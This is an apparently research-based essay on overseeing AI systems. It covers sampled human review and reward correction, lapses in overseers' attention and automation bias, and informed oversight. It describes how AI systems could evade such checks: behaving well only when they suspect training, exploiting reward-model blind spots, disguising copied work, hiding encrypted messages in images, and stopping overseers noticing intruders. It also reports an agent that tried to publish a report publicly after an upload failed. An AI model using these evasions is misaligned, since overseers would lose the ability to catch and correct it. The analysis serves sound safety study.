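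The person's real answer can therefore arrive long after the decision. It is used to check the predictor's guess. In more familiar arrangements, a person either instructs the system or watches it and overrides it when necessary, so she has to work at its pace. Here she can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds. Christiano imagined one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions each day.

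The predictor must have no information about how the coin will land. The system has to estimate what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and the cases that did come up heads are a fair sample of all its decisions only if nothing about a case indicates the result.

Christiano gave two reasons not to lower the probability of consulting the overseer to zero. First, someone who steps in once a century will have forgotten what she is supposed to do, though this matters little if she oversees many machines. Second, the predictor needs data. A good predictor might need very little, since anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, but a weak one might have to consult her regularly.

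With a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the person would have made too, but a system with a weak predictor will make some mistakes she would have caught. He suggested testing whether a predictor is strong by recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusion.

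He acknowledged that good enough predictors might not be available for the systems people build. But he was confident that they would exist by the time AI became broadly as capable as people, because predicting a human never takes superhuman ability. This argument is reasonable for everyday decisions but less convincing for strange ones, where people also have few precedents for predicting one another.

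The proposal comes close to what Shah later asked for. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared it with the normal workflow for supervised learning, in which engineers collect and label data, train the system and then deploy it. All those labels date from before release. Under the proposal, people keep labelling some of the system's current decisions, selected by coin flip. If people start to want something different, their labels will eventually show it, and sooner if more decisions are selected.

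### Correcting a cheap reward

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano gave a rule for training an agent this way. Let A be the overseer's considered judgement of what the agent did, and let R be a reward that is easy to measure, such as the money the agent earned. The agent receives R in every trial. In a randomly chosen fraction e of trials, the overseer also gives her judgement, and the agent receives an additional reward of (A − R)/e.

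Say the agent makes a sale that earns 10, but the overseer would give it only 4 because it misled the customer. She reviews 1% of trials. In 99 trials out of 100 the agent receives 10. In the other it receives 10 + (4 − 10)/0.01, which is −590. The average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−590) = 4, exactly her judgement. In general,

average reward = R + e × (A − R)/e = A

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. It stays unbiased however poor R is, since the correction always makes up the difference.

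The price is noise. Call the gap between the overseer's judgement and the cheap reward d, so that d = A − R, and suppose it is the same in every trial. The additional reward is d/e with probability e and zero otherwise. Its average is d, and the average of its square is e × (d/e)² = d²/e. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

variance = d²/e − d² = d²(1 − e)/e

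The table sets d to 1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the noise in a single trial. The last two columns show how many trials it takes to reduce the noise in the average reward to 0.1, and how many of those the overseer has to judge.

| Fraction reviewed (e) | Variance | Standard deviation | Trials needed | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
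| 10% | 9 | 3 | 900 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 316 | about 10 million | 100 |

Once the review rate e is small, lowering it further barely changes the number of judgements the overseer has to make. An overseer who reviews one trial in 100,000 still has to judge about a hundred before the average settles, and the agent has to run ten million trials. A low review rate is practical only for agents that can run that many, as they can in a simulator.

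Reducing the gap d saves much more of her time, because the number of judgements she needs to make is proportional to d². If the proxy reward comes twice as close to what she thinks, she needs to make a quarter as many. For this reason Christiano also described a version in which a trained model uses all the available information to make a prediction, A′, of A. The agent receives A′ in every trial, plus (A − A′)/e in the trials that the overseer judges. He suggested that e could then be about as small as the model's typical error. If the typical error is 0.01 and e is 1%, the variance is at most 0.01² / 0.01 = 0.01, about ten thousand times less than the 99 in the table.

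Christiano wanted the extra cost of an aligned system to be modest and not to grow with the difficulty of its task. The difficulty of training a model to predict the overseer's approval depends on how complicated that approval is. A harder task doesn't necessarily make approval more complicated, so he saw no reason for the extra cost to rise with it. He imagined people spending several hours, with AI help, evaluating a decision that took a minute. Spending three hours on one decision in a thousand would add an average of about 11 seconds of oversight per decision. He presented the plan informally and said it was "certainly not obvious" that it would work. He added that society could probably tolerate an aligned AI that cost 10% more, or even twice as much.

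Like the coin, the rule works only if the agent can't tell which trials the overseer will judge, a weakness that averages conceal. An agent that could tell would please her in those trials and pursue R in all the others.

### What 5,500 comparisons bought

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested a learned reward on real people. Their reward model plays the role of A′, without the correction term.

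"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, using 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. To measure the effect of human error, the paper repeated the training with a program that judged every comparison correctly according to the task's true reward. It also trained ordinary agents that could see the true reward.

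With 700 correct answers, the robots nearly matched the ordinary agents in every task, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But human answers were clearly better for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

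The games went less well.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to ordinary training with 3,300 correct answers |
| Seaquest | Eventually came close with correct answers, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Eventually came close with correct answers, but failed to beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched ordinary training, even with correct answers |
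| Enduro | Did better with human answers than ordinary training did, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car |

In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of correct answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer correct answers. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences don't mean much.

Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. People guided the run with 5,500 comparisons, which took them about five hours. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had cut the need for human interaction roughly a thousandfold. They added that further savings would hardly matter, because five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the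 computing cost about $25.

That conclusion depends on each comparison taking three to five seconds. If each one took an expert an hour, 5,500 comparisons would take 5,500 hours, and computing would be a negligible share of the total cost.

The researchers also found a tradeoff between t and N. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which viewing time still grew in proportion to length. These may have been too short for Qbert, where the researchers suspected that brief clips confused people.

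### What a sample misses

Sampling works well for common mistakes. If an AI gets 5% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who checks 1,000 of them will see about 50 errors, whether the AI made 10,000 decisions or 100 million.

Small random samples are likely to miss rare mistakes. Suppose that ten of the 100 million decisions are disastrous. A reviewer who checks 0.001% of all the decisions at random has about one chance in ten thousand of seeing at least one of the ten. If she checks 1%, her chance is about 10%. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 26%, which takes around 7,200 hours at one second per decision. A sample with no errors is also weak evidence of safety. If she checks 1,000 decisions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean nearly 300,000 errors.

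Christiano's estimator handles such cases correctly on average, but that helps little in practice. Suppose R and A are both 1 in nearly every trial, but in one trial in a million the agent does something the overseer would score at −1,000,000. If she reviews 1% of trials, she will catch this about once in 100 million trials, and the agent will then receive a single penalty of about 100 million. Until then, it receives the same rewards as an agent with no overseer.

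The review also comes after the agent has acted, so the agent can learn from it not to repeat a disaster, but the review can't prevent the first one. That is tolerable when the agent might make a bad trade, but not when it might cause an explosion.

A trainer can improve on random sampling by reviewing suspicious decisions more often than ordinary ones. The estimator still works if the trainer divides each correction by the probability of reviewing that decision, and if every decision has some chance of being reviewed. If software flags 100,000 of the 100 million decisions, a person can check all the flagged ones in 28 hours. She will find every disaster the software flagged, but if it missed three of the ten, she can look for those only by randomly sampling the 99.9 million unflagged decisions.

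*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the same difficulty for agents that ask permission before they try something new. Such agents may take too many actions, or act too fast, for a person to check each one, so they have to judge which actions are risky. They also need something safe to do while they wait for an answer, and doing nothing may not be safe in a moving car or a falling helicopter.

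More labels don't fully solve the problem, even if every label is perfect. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. He thought this could happen even if scalable oversight were solved and the training signal were perfect, because a system might behave flawlessly throughout training, leaving reviewers nothing to correct, and fail later.

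A developer can search for rare failures by hiring people to find inputs that make the system misbehave and then training it on them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, lists ways this can fall short. Users may come across inputs that the testers never considered, or look for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system may also avoid misbehaving when it suspects that it is in training. And as failures become extremely rare, finding the next one can take more computing time than anyone has, which is the Pong problem with machine time instead of human time.

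Sampling fails in a different way when conditions change, because a sample is informative only about the period it comes from. In the 2017 experiments, people gave judgements less often as training went on. On the Atari games, the planned rate fell to half its starting level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The software also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. A declining rate makes sense when the goal is fixed and the agent's behaviour is settling down, but not for an AI at work in a changing world, where the need for new judgements would depend on events outside the training run. Saunders and colleagues proposed bringing the human back for further periods of oversight whenever the agent's situations began to change, but someone would still have to notice the change.

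The third danger is that the predictor is wrong in situations that nobody checks. Such errors would do little damage if the agent acted at random, but training pushes it towards whatever the predictor scores too highly or fails to block. Road Runner's corner of the screen is a small example. The predictor's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this danger, because the agent can learn to spend its time in the few situations that the predictor gets wrong.

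One defence is to ask people about the cases where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. It also can't reveal a mistake that all three models share. If none of them was trained on clips showing a paddle, a puck or a robot in a certain position, their predictions may agree and all be wrong.

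### Human labels in frontier training

Leading developers publish few figures on how many human judgements go into their most capable models, so there is no reliable public total for 2025 or 2026. They still use human comparisons, but a larger share of the scoring now happens without them than in 2017.

With AI-generated feedback, a language model compares or grades answers according to instructions written by people, who may also check some of the grades. With automatically checkable rewards, a program compares the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or runs code against tests. Either method can score 100 million answers without a person reading any of them.

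In the terms of Christiano's estimator, a test suite is an easy-to-compute reward R and an AI judge is a predictor A′. Neither includes the estimator's correction, which requires people to audit a random sample and the developer to use what they find. Suppose an AI judge grades ten million answers and people audit a random 0.1% of them. At two minutes per answer, those 10,000 audits take 333 hours. If the judge misgrades 1% of the answers, the auditors will find around 100 errors and can estimate the error rate quite well. If it misgrades one answer in a million, they have about a 1% chance of finding any error.

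For a maths problem with a single correct answer, R is close to what people want from the answer. Code is less clear-cut because a set of tests covers only the failures its writer thought of, much as Alice's reward function covered dirt and grass but not lava. A program can pass every test and still contain a flaw that nobody tested for. People then put more effort into writing good tests and less into judging answers. This saves a lot of time because one person's test can score a million programs, but a mistake in the test affects every score.

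## Whether overseers stay attentive and consistent

Even a skilled overseer may look at a bad decision and fail to recognize it, a possibility that calculations about sampling usually leave out. A tired expert can approve something she would have rejected an hour earlier, and someone who has watched a machine get a thousand things right may barely glance at the next one.

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied whether overseers stay attentive and consistent, mostly in people who monitor radar screens, industrial plants and aircraft. Their findings matter for continual feedback because overseeing an AI that works well most of the time is the same kind of job.

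### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to reproduce the problem. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once.

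According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume on the work of tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments found a similar decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It usually finishes within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

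People miss a larger share of signals when the signals are rare or irregular, and when the harmless events between them come quickly. The overseer of a well-behaved AI faces all three conditions. Someone watching Saunders and colleagues' trained Pong agent would have waited about 22 hours between blunders while checking more than one harmless frame every second.

The evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In one experiment, the performance of observers who monitored three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed signals. Mackworth's half hour therefore may not apply to reviewing code, which is much more varied than watching a clock hand.

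Researchers also disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this dispute through 75 years of experiments. Much of the dispute uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of event apart from their willingness to report one of them.

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every action an AI proposes, and rejects an action when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Her suspicion follows one bell curve for safe actions and another for dangerous ones. At first, the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them. The table shows three ways she could come to miss half of the dangerous actions.

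| Reviewer | Dangerous actions rejected | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to object (threshold one standard deviation higher) | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell the two apart (averages one standard deviation apart) | 50% | 16% |
| Approving without looking 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

Some early researchers thought that people become more reluctant to report signals when events are slow, and less able to distinguish them when events are fast. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the claim about fast events, partly because observers in many of the studies raised so few false alarms. They also suggest that observers may stop paying attention for part of a long watch.

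Overseers' attentiveness matters for methods that learn from feedback. The Boltzmann model treats lapses as noise, which is reasonable for comparisons, where an inattentive overseer may pick either clip. But an inattentive overseer will usually approve requests, because that lets the work continue. Her lapses bias her answers toward approval, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

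In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied research on vigilance to automated industrial plants. She argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. But then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be checking it closely.

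Her half-hour limit is stronger than Mackworth's results justify, since a 10% fall in accuracy is serious but far from total failure. Her point about alarms doesn't depend on the exact limit, because it concerns what people do when a system has worked well for a long time.

Designers sometimes required operators to keep a written log to keep them attentive. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A click on an approval button is similarly weak evidence that anyone read the request.

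An operator who only monitors also loses track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no such preparation and may also be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

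*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews later experiments. The experiments found complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than it needs, when other tasks competed for people's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Both affect experts and beginners, and automation bias also affects teams.

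People tend to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but they were still worse at detecting errors than people doing the task by hand.

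The alignment proposals made little use of this research. Shah's essay on the human side of interaction doesn't mention vigilance or automation bias, and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues doesn't cite the classic studies either.

### How well labellers agree

Labellers make mistakes when they compare chatbot responses for training, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists boredom, declining attention and time pressure among the causes. Employers often pay labellers per example, which rewards hurrying. The work can also be mentally and sometimes emotionally demanding.

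A common way to check the quality of feedback is to give two people the same comparison and see whether they agree. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, whose answers OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed about 77% of the time.

To see what such a figure implies, suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, that each labeller is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

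agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to labellers who are right about 84% of the time, or equally to labellers who are right about 16% of the time, since people who make the same mistake also agree. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because two careful people can want different things from a chatbot. Agreement therefore measures consistency, and measuring accuracy requires an independent source of correct answers.

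Labellers can also agree because they all used the same language model. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a summarizing task and looked for signs of AI use in their keystrokes and text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and people are more tempted to use a chatbot to write a summary than to click on the better of two answers. Even so, the judgements that developers pay people to make may come from a chatbot.

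### When more judges make things worse

If labellers make mistakes, an obvious response is to ask several and take the majority. This works well for random errors. Say five people judge the same pair of answers independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Suppose the worse answer is written more persuasively, so each judge has only a 40% chance of being right. The same calculation gives the majority a 32% chance, which is lower than a single judge's.

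Ordinary and misleading questions usually come mixed together. The last column of the table is for an assumed mix of nine ordinary questions to every misleading one.

| Number of judges | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 90% |

The judges would be getting steadily worse at the misleading questions, but a developer who looked only at the last column would think that hiring more of them was solving the problem.

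Shared errors can come from the instructions as well as from the labellers. *Open Problems* gives the example that people asked to choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or insubstantial answers. An evasive answer rarely breaks a rule, so careful labellers who follow the same instructions may all choose it.

The calculation also assumes that the judges work independently. If all five paste the question into the same chatbot and copy its answer, the majority is exactly as reliable as the chatbot. Christiano's reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable decisions into a more reliable one, faces the same problem.

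### What users of AI agents approve

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user. Many ask permission before they run a command, so their makers have detailed records of how people oversee the agents.

The best public data on how oversight changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The data cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

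Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people step in at the right moments. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These people were clearly watching some of the time, but we can't tell from this whether they would have noticed a dangerous command.

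The comparison between new and experienced users needs some care too. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February averaged at least about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some people may simply have been changing a setting they never liked.

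Later that year, Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

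The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although the experiment can't show whether the testers had stopped reading, become reluctant to object or lost the ability to spot the danger. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw 50 requests, so the 5% may be imprecise.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because an attentive person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe. The settings people chose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

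Anthropic had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

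Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. The model checked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 6.3% in sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they were doing.

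A refusal rate of 13.6% would greatly weaken the sampling methods. In the earlier example of ten disasters among 100 million decisions, checking 26% of the decisions gave a 95% chance of finding at least one disaster. A reviewer who recognizes only 13.6% of the disasters she sees would have a 77% chance of finding at least one even if she checked every decision, and on average she would miss more than eight of the ten.

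Inattention does less damage when people's answers only train a model. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, a model with enough records could learn that people object to dangerous commands more often. If they approve 95% of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in a session, the difference is much smaller and the model needs far more data to detect it. But when an approval is the last check before a command runs, averaging over thousands of other decisions can't stop a dangerous command that a user has wrongly approved.

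### Keeping overseers attentive

Mackworth tried telling people to concentrate, but Klein and Feltmate report that it had no effect. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training may help more with recognizing familiar dangers. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Similar practice could perhaps teach an overseer to spot a command that deletes a whole disk, but she couldn't practise on a danger that nobody has thought of.

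Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to remain aware of this bias and to override or stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The research on instructions suggests that awareness alone will achieve little. Separate confirmation is more promising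 if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

Adding reviewers helps only if the rule for combining their answers suits the task. If five independent reviewers each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority vote would refuse only 2% of them, while letting any one reviewer veto a command would stop 52%. The veto would also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer refuses 3% of safe commands, the group would block 14% of them, which most users would find hard to tolerate.

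There is better evidence for breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced it markedly. Rotating overseers would give each of them a rest, but every newcomer has to learn what the AI has been doing. If that takes 15 to 30 minutes, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, a half-hour shift takes 45 to 60 minutes of an overseer's time. Short pauses avoid this extra time because the same person comes back.

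Another remedy is to plant known test cases among the real ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the developer adds a fake dangerous request to every hundred. The overseer now has something to find about a hundred times as often. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals detect more of them even after the signals become rare. Test cases also let the developer tell overseers how they did, and Mackworth found that such feedback reduced the decline.

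Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each test case right after the overseer answers should reduce this problem, since she then knows the AI didn't make the mistake. But test cases can cover only the dangers their author imagined, and overseers may learn to recognize them. Test cases also measure any one person's attention only roughly. Twenty would barely distinguish a reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands from one who catches 30%.

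Asking less often may help more than any of these. Using the figures from Anthropic's experiment, a system that asks about every command, and wears its reviewer down until she catches only 5% of the dangerous ones, would stop about one in twenty. A system that asks about a random 30% of commands, and so keeps her at the early rate of 17%, would stop about as many. To do much better, the system has to choose its requests well, so that the reviewer sees fewer harmless commands and a larger share of the dangerous ones.

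An agent could also ask about larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently think more about plans, although many of those rejections may mean only that the user wanted something different. Approving a sensible plan also doesn't settle how the agent will carry it out. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. An automated check blocked the attempt, which a person who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect.

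## Whether overseers can judge work they could not do themselves

A rested and attentive overseer may still lack the skill to judge the work. The feedback proposals rely on the hope that this is rare, because judging is usually easier than doing. For example, most people can't do a backflip, but they can tell a good one from a bad one.

Puzzles are the clearest support for the hope that overseers can judge work they could not do themselves. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute or two, because every row, column and box only has to contain the digits 1 to 9. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take years to find, but if every step is written out, a reader only has to confirm that each one follows from those before it.

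A long report is harder to judge. If it makes 200 factual claims and cites 60 sources, an overseer can look up the sources, but to learn whether the author left out something important, she has to search the same literature, which is much of the work of writing the report. A plan whose effects appear years later is harder still. She can check its arithmetic and whether its steps fit together, but she can only guess whether it will work, and her guess may be no better than if she had drawn up the plan herself.

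Some research is easier to judge than other research. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts "number-go-up" tasks, where success means a higher score, with conceptual research, such as arguments about how future AI systems will behave. Anyone can read a score, but people evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which the essay calls "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

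### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

Some work is hard to judge because the agent knows something about it that the overseer doesn't. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem with two agents. Agent A produces an output y, and the overseer, B, gives it a reward B(y). The true value of the output, by the overseer's own standards, is U(y). Training pushes A to maximize B(y), which is what the overseer wants only if

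average of B(y), given what A knows = average of U(y), given what A knows

for every output that A might choose. If A knows of an output for which B(y) is higher than U(y), it can earn more than the output is worth. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer enough knowledge of how an output was produced to prevent this.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives the example of an AI that learns to write original novels. It could copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader who compared the two books would spot the copying immediately, but she would first have to know which novel the AI had copied.

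To put numbers on this, suppose the best original story the AI can write would earn 5. A disguised copy of a good novel earns 9 if the overseer doesn't recognize it. If she does, it earns −10, which is its true value to her. With a probability q of being recognized, the copy earns on average

9 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 9 − 19q

Copying therefore pays better than original work whenever q is below about 21%.

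Being cleverer than the AI doesn't help the overseer much, because she lacks the AI's information about which book it copied and has to search the library for it. If the library holds 100,000 books and she has time to compare the story with 100 of them, her chance of finding the copied book, q, is 0.1%. Reading ten times as fast would raise q to only 1%.

In another example, no amount of reading would help the overseer. An AI draws pictures of cats, and the overseer wants to be sure that it isn't hiding messages in them for an outsider. A computer stores the colour of each pixel as a number, and changing the last binary digit makes no visible difference, so the AI could hide a message in those digits. In a picture with no message, the digits would be random. But a well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the outsider's private key, so the overseer has to give both kinds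 of picture the same score.

Taylor and colleagues use this to distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which deals with feedback that requires too many resources to give often. The overseer judging the cat pictures could spend a month on each one and still not know the answer.

### Explanations, transparency and rare penalties

One of several remedies researchers proposed around 2016 was to have the AI explain itself. Arbital uses a Sudoku with many solutions to illustrate why this might work. The AI fills in part of the grid, and the overseer wants to know whether anyone can complete it. If she solves the puzzle herself, her solution probably won't match the AI's part, so she learns little from it. But the AI can answer her question by showing her the rest of its solution.

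Christiano suggested training an AI to produce a report along with each action, and rewarding it for both. For a novel, the report might list the books that the story borrows from. But William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the score of the action. With the numbers above, the AI loses 19 points by admitting to a copy, so it won't admit to it unless the report earns more than that.

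Increasing the reward for reports causes a different problem. Suppose a report earns points according to how much it changes the overseer's assessment, and a confession of plagiarism earns 20. An AI that copies a novel and confesses now gets −10 + 20 = 10, while one that writes an original story has nothing to confess and gets 5. A comment on the Arbital page warns that an AI choosing both its action and its report will favour actions that give it a lot to report.

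Nobody knows what form the reports should take either. A list of borrowed books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and Taylor and colleagues ask what kind of report would also expose an offence the designers never considered. For some offences, no report could reassure the overseer. For example, the AI could prove that a picture contains a hidden message by decoding it, but it has no short proof that a picture contains none.

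Another remedy is transparency, which means letting the overseer see how the AI arrived at its output. If she could follow the whole process, she would know what the AI knows, but according to Arbital, she would first have to understand how the AI works inside. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods then available for interpreting neural networks and concluded that none dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

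Saunders, who also led the Atari experiments with the Blocker, proposed accepting that the overseer will rarely catch the AI and making the penalty large enough to compensate. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, he quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. If the overseer catches one copied novel in 1,000, a penalty of more than 8,991 makes copying worth less than nothing on average:

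0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 8,991 = 0

An AI that understood the rule would then never knowingly copy. But this works only if the overseer has some chance of catching the offence, and she has none with the encrypted pictures. For offences nobody has listed, Saunders considered showing the overseer random pieces of advice about how the AI might be deceiving her. Almost all random text would be useless, and he noted that some of it might persuade her that harmless actions were forbidden.

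He also saw that huge penalties would distort the AI's other choices. An AI facing such a penalty for accidental copying would choose to analyse an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare already exist. When it is uncertain whether something is forbidden, it has an incentive to choose the version that is hardest to detect.

The AI also has to learn about the penalty. If it learns only from rewards it has received, rare penalties are as noisy as the rare corrections in Christiano's rule for improving an easily obtained reward. It would have to submit around 81,000 copied novels and get caught 81 times to estimate its average reward for copying to within about a point. An AI that could reason about the penalty in advance would not need these trials, but the designers would have to be confident that it reasoned correctly.

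### Rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer needs any of this, since she could give an action a low rating if she can't see why it is good. That would limit the AI to actions she can follow, but Dai thought this would be acceptable if amplification, in which AI assistants take over parts of her task, could make her more capable later.

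Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Surgeons, for example, used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and a rule against unexplained treatments would have denied them to patients. Amplification might eventually let the overseer understand a particular action, but by then a more capable AI would have found others that she couldn't understand.

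An AI that gives up all such actions will do worse than one that doesn't. Alignment researchers say it sacrifices competitiveness, meaning people who want results would have a reason to use a less safe system. Christiano also doubted that the rule was clear. Every action has some consequences the overseer foresees and many she doesn't, so she can't sort actions neatly into those she understands and those she doesn't.

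Dai then suggested that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it. Christiano replied that someone who works out a sophisticated decision herself usually knows why it works. An AI in training, however, searches for whatever the overseer will rate highly. If she rewards it whenever her network appears to be free of intruders, it may find a way to stop her from noticing them.

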